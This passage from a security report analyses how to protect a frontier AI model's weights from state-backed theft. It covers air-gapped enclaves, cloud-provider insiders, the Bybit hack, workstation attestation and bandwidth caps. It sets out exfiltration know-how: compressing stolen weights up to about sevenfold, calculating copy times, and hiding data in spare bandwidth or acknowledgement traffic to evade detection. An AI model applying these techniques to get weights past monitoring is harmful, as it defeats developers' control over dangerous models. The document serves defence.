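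| Enclave attached to an ordinary company network | Weights, from bulk copying over the network | Research code and methods; the machines on which engineers write code for the enclave | Secure rooms for the enclave, and delays while code gets approval |
| Enclaves inside an air-gapped network | Weights, research code and internal outputs | Whatever people remember; hardware that someone altered before delivery | Secure rooms for every terminal, no internet at researchers' desks, no direct service to the public |

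The middle course would satisfy Microsoft's sentence, which mentions only weights. It makes use of a developer's ability to gather weights in one place, which RAND observes is much harder to do with insights. Its weakness is that an attacker who reaches an engineer's machine from the internet can try to insert malicious code into a program before review, and the enclave's security then depends on the reviewers noticing it.

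Leading developers may not have reached even SL3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* cites a Financial Times report that security assessments place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below that level, though Reuters could not verify the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, says in Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that protection against a state like China would require isolating systems from outside networks and limiting employees' access, which could slow model development.

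A developer can postpone much of that disruption. The blog post *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO* recommends starting with preparations that hardly affect anyone's work. A company could lay the extra network cables now and leave them unused. It could also record, with employees' consent, which websites they rely on, to find out what an air gap would break.

### People with physical access who work for someone else

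A boundary on a network diagram can leave out people with physical access to the machines. This became a public dispute over Anthropic, whose Claude models run in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The company's ASL-3 standard promised protection against corporate spies but not against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic had widened that exclusion on 14 May 2025 from one that explicitly covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

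Later in 2025 a critic argued that Anthropic was breaking its own policy. The critic said a senior executive at one of the three providers could order a team to take Claude's weights. The team would have almost unlimited physical access to the servers, so it could read the weights out of a running machine, and it could alter the entry records. These people would be corporate spies, whom the standard covered. The critic estimated about a 6 per cent chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year, but held that the promise applied even to unlikely thefts.

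Anthropic's deputy security chief answered that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment, and could not discuss particular partners. Another employee first said the scenario fell outside the standard, because people at a provider with access to the systems could count as insiders. The critic objected that "insiders" normally means a company's own staff, and that the broader reading would exclude perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 people where readers expected 50 to 100. The employee then clarified that he had meant people with authorised access to the weights. Provider staff who could reach the machines but lacked that authorisation were in scope, and his impression was that Anthropic was well protected against them.

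The argument then moved from wording to engineering. Defenders of the providers pointed to Amazon's Nitro system, which gives Amazon's own administrators no way to read customers' data. The security firm NCC Group had found no gaps in the system that would undermine this claim. A person can stand next to a server, the defenders said, without having access to what it processes. The critic replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success, and that Anthropic's own paper on protecting models during inference listed safeguards that most data centres lacked.

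Public evidence does not establish whether Anthropic met its standard. The review of Nitro is good evidence about administrators who misuse their accounts, but much weaker evidence about a team that can open a server's case and attach equipment. The critic never showed that such a team could succeed against the servers Anthropic actually uses. He has the better case on the policy's wording, since even an employee defending the policy read it first one way and then the other. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026.

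The SL5 draft ties its rules to the room, so it doesn't have to settle who counts as an insider. Anyone who enters a Red Zone without the highest vetting level needs a continuous escort, whether they work for the developer, a data-centre company or a firm that repairs the cooling. Microsoft runs its own data centres, so many of these people would be its employees, but a policy that covered only researchers would still miss the technicians who replace drives. If Microsoft rents space or computing power for a critical model, its contract would have to give it entry records that the provider cannot edit and control over who enters the room.

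## Building a workstation that resists tampering

In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit after taking over the laptop of a developer at Safe{Wallet}, whose software Bybit's staff used to approve transfers. Microsoft's workstations would have to prevent a state from reaching a guarded asset this way, through the computer of someone with permission to work on it.

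### The Bybit theft, step by step

The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), a short public notice that doesn't describe the method. The method is known mainly from an investigation by Safe{Wallet} and the security firm Mandiant. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) quotes the preliminary findings. On 4 February a developer with unusually wide access downloaded a project disguised as a stock-investment simulator, probably after being talked into it. The project connected to a web address registered two days earlier, and the attackers gained control of the developer's machine.

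The laptop was useful to the attackers because it held session tokens, temporary credentials that a cloud service issues after a login so the user doesn't have to log in again for every action. Safe{Wallet} required multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides the password, but anyone who copied a token could skip that check because the token showed that the user had already passed it. *Bit ByBit*, the security company Elastic's reconstruction from several investigations, dates the first use of the tokens to 5 February and gives their lifetime as 12 hours. The attackers were still active in the cloud account on 17 February, so they probably took new tokens as the developer logged in again. They also matched their activity to the developer's working schedule.

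By 19 February the attackers had altered the code of Safe{Wallet}'s website so that Bybit's approvers would see an ordinary transfer while signing a different one. They restored the clean code two minutes after the theft on 21 February, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*, and also wiped their malware and the command history from the laptop. Bybit (2025) said outside investigators had found no compromise of its own systems. Bybit had an interest in saying so, but Safe{Wallet} accepts in a statement published by the Safe Ecosystem Foundation that the attack came through its developer's machine.

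The controls in this table are inferences from that sequence.

| What the attackers did | Control | Likely effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Got the developer to run a downloaded project | No browsing or messaging on the work machine, and only approved code runs | Stops this way in |
| Controlled the laptop over the internet | The machine can connect only to the company's own servers | Cuts off the attackers' commands |
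| Used the tokens from a computer of their own | Tokens work only with a key inside the approved workstation | Makes copied tokens useless, though malware can still act from the laptop itself |
| Altered the website's code | Changes to live code need a second person, working on a separate machine | One developer's access is no longer enough |
| Showed the approvers a false transaction | Approvers check the details on an independent device | Lets them notice the mismatch |
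| Erased their traces | The laptop sends its records elsewhere as it creates them | Preserves the evidence |

Bybit already required several people to approve a transfer, a stricter form of two-party authorisation. The safeguard failed because the approvers relied on the same altered website. A laboratory that requires two people to approve the release of a decryption key needs to show each of them the request on a screen that the requester's workstation does not control.

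The case is good evidence of how a state gets in, but not much evidence of how one would copy weights. The attackers only had to change some website code, so a bandwidth cap would not have hindered them.

### Buying and inspecting the machines

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues appears to have no control dedicated to workstations, so whoever specifies them has to assemble the requirements from several places. The draft has controls for the rooms where the terminals stand and for the AI chips in the enclave. Its rules on device identity and attestation apply to those chips, but they would suit a workstation equally well.

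A state could alter a workstation at the factory or in transit, so the draft asks developers to check for counterfeit parts, verify where components came from, examine configuration settings and physically inspect the equipment. NIST's methods for such assessments include X-ray inspection and penetration testing, in which specialists attack the product to find its weaknesses. A careful buyer would also replace the firmware with a copy directly from the maker, although this does not remove an implant in a chip that the update does not change.

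Inspecting a sample of workstations is much better at detecting widespread tampering than a single altered machine. Suppose a laboratory buys 200 workstations and takes 20 of them apart. If a supplier has altered ten, the chance that the sample includes at least one is about 66 per cent. If it has altered only one, which is enough for a state targeting a single engineer, the chance is 10 per cent. The inspector still has to recognise the alteration.

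The buyer can make that kind of targeting harder by keeping the supplier from learning who will use which machine. It can order ordinary models in bulk through a general purchasing account, draw machines from the stock at random and assign them only after inspection. Packaging with numbered, photographed seals protects them between the warehouse and the desk. Thiergart and colleagues also recommend using more than one supplier for critical components where possible. For workstations, this means maintaining two sets of firmware, but it gives some protection if one maker is compromised.

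### Verified start-up and attestation

A root of trust is a hardware component that holds the keys and runs the checks on which all the machine's other checks depend. When the computer powers on, the processor first runs a small program the manufacturer fixed in the hardware. That program checks the signature on the firmware, the firmware checks the operating system's loader, and the loader checks the operating system. If a signature is wrong, the machine stops. This is verified start-up, which PC makers call secure boot.

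A valid signature does not show that the software is safe, since an old version with a known flaw has one too. The machine therefore also keeps a measurement of what it started. Before each component runs, the one before it computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the component changes. It passes the hash to a security chip, usually a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which combines it with the value it already holds:

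new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the next component)

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two values end to end. The register starts from a fixed value at power-on, so its final value depends on every component and their order. Malware that arrives later cannot directly set the register to the value a clean machine would have produced.

With attestation, a server can check this result before it accepts a connection. The server sends the workstation a random number. The TPM signs that number together with its register values, using a key that never leaves the chip. The server checks that the signature is valid, that the key belongs to a workstation the company issued, and that the values are on the approved list. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer.

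An infected computer might still forward the server's request to a clean workstation and return that machine's response. The company can prevent this by tying the encrypted connection to the workstation that responded. It can tie session tokens to the machine in the same way, which would have made the tokens from the Safe{Wallet} laptop useless on the attackers' computer.

Attestation covers only the machine's state at start-up. If an attacker exploits a flaw in an approved program while it is running, the values recorded at start-up stay the same. Restarting every workstation daily from a read-only copy of its software removes malware that exists only in memory and forces the attacker to break in again, but the attacker can use the same flaw until it is fixed.

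Every firmware update changes the expected values, so the security team has to add the new ones to the approved list before installing the update, or the update will lock everyone out. The team should remove the old values soon afterwards so that an attacker can't go back to a flawed version. Anyone who can edit the list can admit a compromised machine, so changes to it should also require two people.

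### Approved software and hardware login keys

Allowlisting blocks every program that the company has not approved. Anthropic uses it on employees' computers as part of its ASL-3 protections. It is easy to apply to an accountant's laptop but awkward on a developer's, because developers create new programs all day. An older Microsoft post on configuring Windows 10 raises the problem of a software company whose staff cannot test their own code because it is not yet on the list.

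Exempting programming tools from the allowlist would defeat its purpose. Most AI research uses Python, which runs scripts through an interpreter, and once the interpreter is allowed, it will run any script. According to Elastic, the malicious project in the Safe{Wallet} case was a Python application. NIST suggests that an allowlist can also cover scripts and software libraries, but a researcher who edits a script every few minutes cannot wait for approval each time.

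It is better to move unapproved code off the workstation and run it in a confined environment on the SL5 network. The workstation then runs only an editor and a program for connecting to other machines, both on the approved list. This division fits the SL5 draft, which calls for developers to apply allowlisting principles to software outside those environments. The editor needs the same scrutiny as any other approved program because many editors can install extensions and run commands.

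The engineer logs in with a hardware key, a small device that holds a secret and uses it to sign a challenge from the server. The signature covers the address of the site that requested it, so a signature captured by a fake login page won't work on the real site. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) recommends such keys against phishing, along with checking the condition of the device used to connect at the time of access.

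The device check is necessary because a login key protects only the login. Malware can copy the session token afterward. Google Cloud's *H2 2025 Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2025) describes advanced attackers who bypass multi-factor authentication by stealing session cookies, the browser's equivalent of these tokens. Many keys also require a touch, which shows that a person is present but not what that person is approving. For the most sensitive actions, the key or a separate device should have its own small display to show what is being approved.

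### Closing the ports and cutting off the internet

A second theft shows why a workstation needs more than a locked-down browser. In 2025 hackers invited a developer at a cryptocurrency company to collaborate on an open-source project. Google Cloud attributes the operation, with moderate confidence, to the same North Korean group that robbed Bybit. The developer downloaded the files to a personal device, then sent them to the work computer by AirDrop, Apple's wireless file-sharing system. The developer opened them in an AI-assisted code editor and ended up running the malicious code, which installed a back door disguised as a standard cloud tool. The attackers eventually stole several million dollars.

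The company's internet filters could not detect a file sent directly between two devices on a desk. Google Cloud advises companies to disable or restrict wireless file sharing and to block unmanaged external storage. For a critical model, removing the Wi-Fi and Bluetooth hardware, along with the camera and microphone, would be safer because software can switch a disabled radio back on.

Removable storage is also a common way for insiders to take data out. Google Cloud describes a study of 1,002 insider cases in American legal documents, 909 of which involved copying data. Email and USB storage were the most common routes over the whole period from 2008 to 2025, and in 35 per cent of the copying cases the insider used more than one route. The study includes only cases that employers noticed and pursued legally, so it probably underrepresents skilled spies. It still suggests that many thieves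 would switch to another route if only USB drives were blocked.

Keyboards and mice need a connection, but many USB filters accept whatever device type the hardware reports, so a malicious cable can pass as a keyboard. The sturdier solution is to connect the keyboard and mouse inside a locked case and to fill or remove the unused sockets, including those for extra screens and printers. An engineer who needs to bring in a file then takes it to the screening area at the edge of the protected network, so nobody needs a drive at the desk. The custodians of the weights keep the encrypted drives for bulk transfers between enclaves.

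Email and web browsing have to move to a different computer because both bring in material from strangers. On an air-gapped network, this separation is automatic. If the developer has only attached an enclave to an ordinary company network, it has to give each user two computers and avoid any convenience that would reconnect them, such as a shared clipboard or a wireless keyboard that switches between them.

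### Repair, loss and disposal

A workstation that has left the company's control cannot be trusted again, however clean it looks. Repair technicians therefore come to the machine, under escort, and use parts from the inspected stock. If they cannot fix it there, the company replaces it. A pool of ready machines limits the disruption and lets an engineer who notices a broken seal report it without losing a day's work.

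Before a machine permanently leaves the room, an administrator removes its key from the list of approved workstations and cancels its sessions. Staff then erase the encryption keys and destroy the storage. They follow the same sequence within minutes when someone loses a laptop. Destroying the storage protects old files, but revoking the workstation's key is more urgent because a thief may be more interested in logging in.

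### Resistant, evident and responding

Tamper-resistant hardware is hard to alter. Tamper-evident hardware shows afterwards that someone has altered it, for example through a broken seal. Tamper-responding hardware acts during the attack, usually by erasing its secret keys. Microsoft asks only for tamper-resistant hardware, although a guarded machine that shows clear evidence of tampering may be more useful than a tamper-resistant one that nobody inspects.

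The American standard FIPS 140-3 grades physical protection in four levels. It certifies cryptographic modules, such as a security chip or an encryption box, not whole computers.

| FIPS 140-3 level | Physical protection |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts, with no special protection |
| 2 | Evidence of tampering, such as seals or coatings, or locks that resist picking |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or hard coating; the module erases its secrets if someone opens a removable cover or door |
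| 4 | A complete protective envelope that detects penetration from any direction and erases the secrets; defences against abnormal voltage and temperature |

Thiergart and colleagues require at least Level 3 for the devices that encrypt traffic between sites. No ordinary commercial computer, taken as a whole, comes close to that level. Its TPM may have a certificate, often at Level 2, but the keyboard, screen, memory and main circuit board have none. Many business models have a switch that records when someone opens the case, and some can lock the machine in response. These features are worth buying, but someone who can avoid or reset the switch can still attach a device between the keyboard and the main circuit board.

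How long a machine must resist tampering depends on how soon a guard arrives. The SL5 draft applies the response times for American intelligence facilities, which are 5 minutes where sensitive material lies in the open and 15 minutes where staff lock it in approved containers when they leave. A terminal in such a room needs a case that takes longer than the response time to open without visible damage. A laptop in a hotel room may have to withstand eight hours of undisturbed work by specialists, and a stolen laptop has to protect the secrets on it for as long as they matter. Few companies could buy a laptop that reliably meets either requirement against a state.

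### Laptop, terminal or secure room

Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish propose locked-down laptops and secure rooms in an opinion piece on protecting models from leaks. They want outside auditors to be able to study a model's weights without receiving a copy, and the same approach suits a developer's own researchers. One of their examples of a leak involves a model from the French developer Mistral, which leaked in January 2024. According to press reports, Mistral had shared the full model with a few companies, and an employee of one of them leaked it.

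A locked-down laptop can do the work itself, or it can serve as a terminal that only displays a session running on a company server. A third design puts the terminal in a secure room, where it is fixed to the desk and people leave their phones outside. The table compares the three designs, and its assessments are inferences from how each one works.

| | Dedicated locked-down laptop | Portable terminal for a remote session | Terminal fixed in a secure room |
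| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it stores | Code, results and login secrets | Login secrets only | Login secrets only |
| What a thief gets | Encrypted files, possibly for later decryption | A device that stops working once the company revokes it | Little, after a difficult break-in |
| What malware can do | Read files and act as the engineer | Watch the session and type as the engineer | The same, but with no direct route to the internet |
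| Photographing the screen | Easy anywhere | Easy anywhere | Requires smuggling in a camera |
| Undisturbed time for tampering | Hours or days | Hours or days | Minutes, if the alarm works |
| Best suited to | Work on lower-risk models | An enclave attached to an ordinary company network | A critical model on an air-gapped network |

The remote session should run on a development server outside the weight enclave, because the SL5 design bans interactive work inside the enclave. That server is a valuable target because it holds many engineers' work. The company therefore has to protect it at least as well as the terminals, and keep one engineer's session from reaching another's.

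The terminal itself has to be hardened. If an engineer opens a secure session from an ordinary laptop, malware on the laptop can capture the screen and send keystrokes, however well the company protects the other end. For a critical model, the fixed terminal is the only one of the three designs that protects adequately against cameras and prolonged tampering. Volkov and colleagues' guesses at the loss of productivity range from 20 per cent to a factor of ten.

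### What passes through a screen and a keyboard

Volkov and colleagues call this human-bandwidth access, because the user can take out only what a person can read or type. If that limit holds, someone typing 60 words a minute, or about five characters a second, would need about 12,000 years to copy the 1.9 terabytes of the MAI-Thinking-1 base model at one byte per character.

A screen can show far more than a person can read. A full high-definition picture refreshed 60 times a second amounts to about 370 million bytes per second. A camera that recovered a thousandth of that as usable data would need about two months to collect 1.9 terabytes, provided that the terminal could display the weights. The main protection for the weights is therefore that the development server cannot read them and that anything leaving the enclave is subject to the bandwidth cap. The screen is a second barrier,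 but it limits leakage to what a person can read only if nobody can bring in a camera.

Human-bandwidth access gives much weaker protection to anything small. A 32-byte decryption key is 64 characters in hexadecimal, which someone can copy onto paper in a couple of minutes, so no screen should show one. A training pipeline of 50,000 lines would fill 1,000 screens of 50 lines each, and someone with a phone could photograph them all in under an hour and a half at one picture every five seconds. A person can also use the keyboard to type in a short malicious program that no file scanner has checked.

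### Microsoft's guidance and its own devices

Microsoft uses the term privileged access workstation for a dedicated, hardened computer that administrators use only for their most sensitive tasks. The underlying rule is that any device that controls a system must be at least as trustworthy as that system. An engineer may therefore use a hardened workstation to connect to a less secure machine, but should never control that workstation from an ordinary laptop.

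The Windows 10 framework in Microsoft's post has five levels of hardening, with level 1 the strictest. Levels 5 to 3 cover general business computers. Level 2 is for developers and testers, whom attackers target to steal credentials and tamper with software. Level 1 is for administrators, who in Microsoft's view face the highest risk. Microsoft had not finished the guidance for levels 1 and 2 when it published the post. Even level 3 could take an organisation more than 90 days to introduce, partly because removing employees' administrator rights can be slow.

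Microsoft has since applied some of this to its own staff through the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme it announced in November 2023. According to Microsoft's *September 2024 progress report* (2024), it distributed more than 15,000 locked-down devices for production work in three months. It also removed obstacles to enforcing stricter device rules for over 75,000 users. This shows that Microsoft can issue far more hardened computers than work on a single critical model would require.

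The report does not show that those devices could withstand an attack by a state. It gives no specification for "locked-down", describes no test of resistance to physical tampering, and does not mention AI researchers as recipients. Microsoft does conclude from the programme that developers tend to work around security rules that hurt their productivity, which applies directly to AI researchers. Researchers whose workstations lack email and USB sockets will be tempted to find workarounds unless the company also provides a quick, approved way to bring in a file.

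### What remains possible

An attacker can avoid the workstation's defences by compromising the systems that manage it. One server may build the software for every machine, another may hold the list of approved start-up values, and a few administrators may control both. An attacker who controlled both servers could give every workstation malicious software that passes every check. The company has to keep these servers on the protected network, require two people for each change, and give the administrators workstations at least as well protected as the ones they manage.

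Attackers can also still exploit flaws in approved software or alter the chips that do the checking. A state with a stock of zero-days may be able to take over a running editor or remote-session program, though it would first have to get its input onto an isolated network. An implant inside the root of trust could let a compromised machine pass every check. Planting one probably requires access to a chip maker or its suppliers, which OC5 attackers are more likely to have than OC4 ones. Buying from two makers limits how many machines one implant can affect, but it does not protect an engineer who receives an altered machine.

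A recruited or coerced engineer doesn't need to tamper with the workstation. Even the best workstation will accept that person's login, display whatever the job permits and submit code for signing as usual. It can tie each action to one person at one machine, but someone else still has to notice that the actions are wrong.

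## Setting and enforcing the bandwidth cap

Of Microsoft's three measures, only the bandwidth cap could still protect the weights after an intruder has taken over the machines that hold them. Ryan Greenblatt made this argument in Redwood Research's 2024 *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. Most secrets, such as emails or source code, are small enough to copy out of a network in seconds, so the defender has to keep the intruder from reaching them at all. But weights are so large that copying them over a slow enough connection would take months or years, whatever software the intruder controls.

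A bandwidth cap works only if the data that must legitimately leave is small compared with the weights, which is harder to arrange for a public service than for internal research. Greenblatt guessed that there was a 25 per cent chance of a cheap upload limit that would force thieves to break into the building, and a 60 per cent chance that limiting uploads would at least be a useful line of defence. He was considering a model that serves customers, and he said he was not a security expert. The odds should be better for an enclave that only a developer's own researchers use. Even there, a cap doesn't stop an intruder from running the model in place and reading its answers.

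### How long a copy takes

The time a thief needs to copy the weights is

T = S / (k × u × C)

S is the size of the weights in bits, and k is the factor by which the thief can shrink them before sending. C is the cap in bits per second, and u is the share of the cap that the thief can use. Engineers usually state file sizes in bytes and link speeds in bits per second. A byte is eight bits, so mixing them up makes a cap look eight times stronger or weaker than it is.

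The example model has one trillion weights stored at one byte each, for a total of 1 terabyte (TB). MAI-Thinking-1 would be about this size if Microsoft stored it at one byte per weight instead of two. The table assumes the thief can use the whole cap, so u is 1.

| Cap | No compression | Fourfold compression | Sevenfold compression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 3 minutes | 2 minutes |
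| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 23 days | 13 days |
| 51 kbit/s | 5 years | 15 months | 9 months |
| 13 kbit/s | Nearly 20 years | 5 years | Just under 3 years |

Making the theft take five years therefore requires a cap of about 51 kbit/s, or 13 kbit/s if the thief can compress the weights fourfold. The lower rate still carries about 1,600 characters of plain text a second, or roughly a page every two seconds, which is plenty for one person reading answers but very little for a laboratory.

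These times grow in proportion to model size. A reader commenting under Roy Rinberg's post *Text compression can be used to help secure model weights* (2026) puts current frontier models at 1 to 10 TB and quotes the phrase "multi-terabyte model weights" from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Smaller models are harder to protect with a bandwidth cap. One with 100 billion weights would cross a 1 Mbit/s link in nine days without compression, and developers have good reason to build small models, which are cheaper to run.

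The share u is the hardest term to estimate. Another comment under the same post suggests that somebody would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for a whole day, as would happen if a thief took all of its outgoing bandwidth. A careful thief would use only the spare capacity or hide data inside permitted traffic, which usually yields a much smaller share. If normal work fills 60 per cent of a 1 Mbit/s cap, a thief using only the rest needs 231 days instead of 93. The designer should still assume that u is 1, because normal traffic may drop to almost nothing at night and an intruder who controls the servers can compress legitimate traffic to make room.

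### How far a thief can shrink the weights

Developers already compress weights to run models more cheaply, often to four bits each, but they stop where the model would get noticeably worse or slower. A thief can compress them further because the stolen file only has to contain enough information to rebuild a working model later, on the thief's own computers.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, measured how much this freedom helps. They split each layer's weights into small groups and, for each group, stored only the position of its closest match in a short list of typical groups. They then compressed the remaining error in the same way, up to four times. To recover the model, they rebuilt approximate weights from the lists and trained them further on ordinary text. The table gives accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing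 scores about 25 per cent.

| Model | Bits per weight | MMLU accuracy after recovery | Accuracy of the original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 55.5% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 54.9% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 48.4% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 65.5% | 70.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 61.2% | 70.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.52 | 48.5% | 70.5% |

The best result compresses the smaller model to 1.15 bits per weight. A standard compression method at the same size left that model performing no better than chance. Brown and colleagues call the best result 16-fold compression from 16-bit weights, although 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14. Starting from one byte per weight, as in the 1 TB example, the factor is about seven.

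The exam score also overstates the recovery. The recovered model's average error in predicting web text rose from 3.28 to 3.69, a clear loss of quality. The larger model did much worse at similar sizes, but it received only 50 million tokens of recovery training, while the smaller one received one billion. The experiment therefore can't show whether larger models are harder to compress or this one needed more training, which a state could afford.

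The paper also raises the possibility of 160-fold compression, to 0.1 bits per weight, for the much larger Llama-3-70B. At 0.1 bits per weight, the 1 TB model would shrink to 12.5 gigabytes (GB) and cross a 1 Mbit/s link in 28 hours. The 160-fold figure is based only on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals. Nobody rebuilt the model and tested it, so the figure is a reason to leave a margin but not a basis for planning. Sevenfold compression is a sensible assumption for now, and the developer should repeat the measurement on its own model, since nobody else can lawfully do so.

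To compress the weights before taking them out, a thief must read all of them and do a lot of arithmetic inside the enclave. This is a serious obstacle if the enclave runs only signed code. But if the developer already keeps a four-bit copy there to make inference cheaper, the thief can avoid this obstacle by starting from that copy. S in the formula should therefore be the size of the smallest usable copy in the enclave.

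Making the weights themselves harder to steal has helped little so far. Brown and colleagues trained a model to resist compression, but this made it only 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress. They also examined an idea Greenblatt mentions, regularly rearranging the weights in ways that leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. They found an easy way to undo the rearrangement for a single layer, but recovering a whole model at once was much harder. A hidden watermark in the weights survived further training and could show where and when a stolen copy originated, but it would not have slowed the theft.

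### Choosing how long the cap must hold

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes thefts by speed. Some finish before anyone can react. Others take days or weeks, which gives a security team a chance to step in. The slowest take months or years, by which time the model may no longer be worth having. A developer can set the cap low enough that copying the weights would take longer than detecting the theft, or would not finish until the model is obsolete.

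Basing the cap on detection time allows it to be much higher, but the developer has to know how long an intruder could go unnoticed. Recent cases give a rough idea. The hackers who robbed Bybit were inside Safe{Wallet}'s systems for 17 days before the theft exposed them. With sevenfold compression, that would have been enough time to take the 1 TB model over a 1 Mbit/s link. At Anthropic, a few contractors used models without authorisation through a flaw that stayed open for several weeks in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip. Although nobody took weights and the contractors weren't working for a state, the case shows that a fast response does not make up for slow detection.

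States may stay hidden for much longer, since some of their techniques have gone undiscovered for years. An industry average would be misleading because it can include only detected intrusions, many of them by extortion gangs, who announce themselves to get paid.

A simple model shows how strongly the cap depends on the quality of detection. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance p of catching the thief each day, so the thief stays hidden for T days with probability (1 − p)^T. Their value for p, 0.1 per cent, is an assumption. The table shows how long the cap must hold for a 95 per cent chance of catching the thief, and the resulting cap for the 1 TB model with sevenfold compression.

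| Chance of detection per day | Time needed for a 95% chance | Highest cap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 58 days | 228 kbit/s |
| 1% | 298 days | 45 kbit/s |
| 0.1% | 8.2 years | 4.4 kbit/s |

Raising the daily chance of detection from 0.1 to 1 per cent allows a cap ten times higher, so spending on monitoring can give researchers more bandwidth. The model overestimates the chance of detection in one respect, because it treats each day as an independent chance to catch the intruder. If the intruder has found a blind spot in the monitoring, the theft is no more likely to have been detected after a hundred days than after one. The developer also needs time to confirm an alarm and cut the link.

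Setting the cap so that the model is obsolete before a thief could finish copying it avoids this uncertainty, because it works even if nobody ever notices the thief. A cap of about 18 kbit/s would stretch the theft of the example model to two years, by which time the model should be far behind the frontier. Planning for five years leaves a margin in case progress is slower. A model that could help someone build a weapon would still be dangerous after it fell behind the frontier, so its cap must prevent a full copy for as long as a thief could reach the weights.

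### A total budget beside the rate

A rate limit restricts how much data can leave per second but not in total. At 1 Mbit/s, 10.8 GB can leave every day, and a thief who uses a tenth of that capacity can take the sevenfold-compressed weights, about 144 GB, in a little over four months. Lowering the rate slows the thief but also delays legitimate work, because the link must handle peak demand.

Greenblatt therefore proposed limiting the total data that ever leaves. If the developer sets a lifetime budget of 100 GB for the example model, a thief who uses the entire budget still can't get a full copy at sevenfold compression. Spread over three years, 100 GB comes to 91 MB a day, which a 1 Mbit/s link can carry in about 12 minutes. Researchers can send short bursts at the full rate as long as the link is idle most of the time. A budget is also the only way to protect a model that will never be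 harmless, since the whole file eventually gets out at any steady rate.

The budget has to count every bit transmitted, including addresses, error messages and administrators' sessions, because an intruder can put data in any of them. It must not reset each month, or a thief can wait for the next reset and continue. If several enclaves hold copies of the same model, they have to share one budget. Closely related versions should share it too, since pieces of one may help fill gaps in another.

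An intruder or a fault might disable the counter that tracks how much data has been sent, leaving the rate cap as the fallback. At 1 Mbit/s, stealing the example model would take 13 days, so someone should check the counter in person at least once a week. When the data budget runs out, the link should stop until two people approve an increase. They need to know that each increase also raises the maximum amount of data a thief could already have.

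A budget of this size protects only large files, because a decryption key is small enough to send over any usable link. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) makes the same point about very slow hidden channels, whose low speed may delay bulk theft of weights but not the theft of small secrets.

### Ways to enforce the cap

Microsoft asks for "physical" limits, which excludes the cheapest method, a rule in a firewall or operating system. The table compares the options, with assessments inferred from how each one works.

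| Method | What an intruder must do to beat it | Ease of changing it | Best use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software rule | Become an administrator | Minutes | Measuring how much traffic normal work needs |
| Dedicated rate-limiting device | Exploit a flaw in the device, alter it before delivery, or reach it in person | A visit by two people | The main cap, if the rate may need to change |
| Physically slow link | Replace or bypass the hardware in person | New hardware | The final limit behind the device |
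| One-way inbound link | Replace or bypass the hardware in person | New hardware | Bringing in data and code without opening a way out |

A software rule is still a good start. The developer can set it well above normal traffic, see what breaks, and lower it step by step. That way, the developer can learn how low the hardware cap can go before buying any hardware.

A dedicated device in the cable passes data on at a fixed rate. It should be as simple as possible and have no remote administration, so that changing the rate requires a physical switch inside a locked case. It should block traffic if it loses power or develops a fault. The device is still a small computer that a state could have altered before delivery. Placing two devices from different makers in series reduces that risk because the cap holds as long as either works. Thiergart and colleagues already require this arrangement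 for the encryption devices between sites.

In Greenblatt's design, the cable can carry data only at a limited rate, so copying the weights would take a long time even if all the monitoring failed. Ordinary network equipment is too fast for this. Even the slowest Ethernet in common use, at 10 Mbit/s, could transmit the example model in nine days uncompressed, or in a little over one day with sevenfold compression. A serial line is a better choice. At 9,600 bits per second it carries about 960 bytes a second, so the compressed weights (144 GB) would take nearly five years. At 115,200 bits per second, a common higher setting, they would take just under five months. Software on the connected computer normally chooses the setting, so an intruder could raise it. To prevent this, the line needs a converter outside the intruder's reach, with a fixed clock that makes it unable to read anything faster.

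A one-way link lets data in but not out. It is typically an optical fibre with a light source only at the outer end and a sensor only at the inner end. Ordinary downloads also send data out, because the receiving computer typically confirms every two packets with a message of at least 40 bytes. Bringing in training data at 10 Gbit/s would therefore send out around 130 Mbit/s of confirmations, in which an intruder could try to hide weights. If the confirmations had to fit under a 1 Mbit/s cap, data could come in at only about 75 Mbit/s.

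Without confirmations, the sender can't tell whether a file arrived intact, so it has to send everything twice or add redundant data that the receiver can use to repair errors. The receiver can then report success in a few bytes per file over the capped link. Greenblatt thought one-way cables could help but did not know how hard it would be to guarantee that they worked in only one direction.

He also wanted several independent systems to measure outgoing traffic. An optical splitter diverts part of the light in a fibre to a separate counter, which can read the traffic but not alter it. Each counter should come from a different manufacturing process and show its total on an attached screen instead of reporting over a network. The counters can track how much of the cumulative budget has been used, and a disagreement between them serves as an alarm.

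### Routes around the cap

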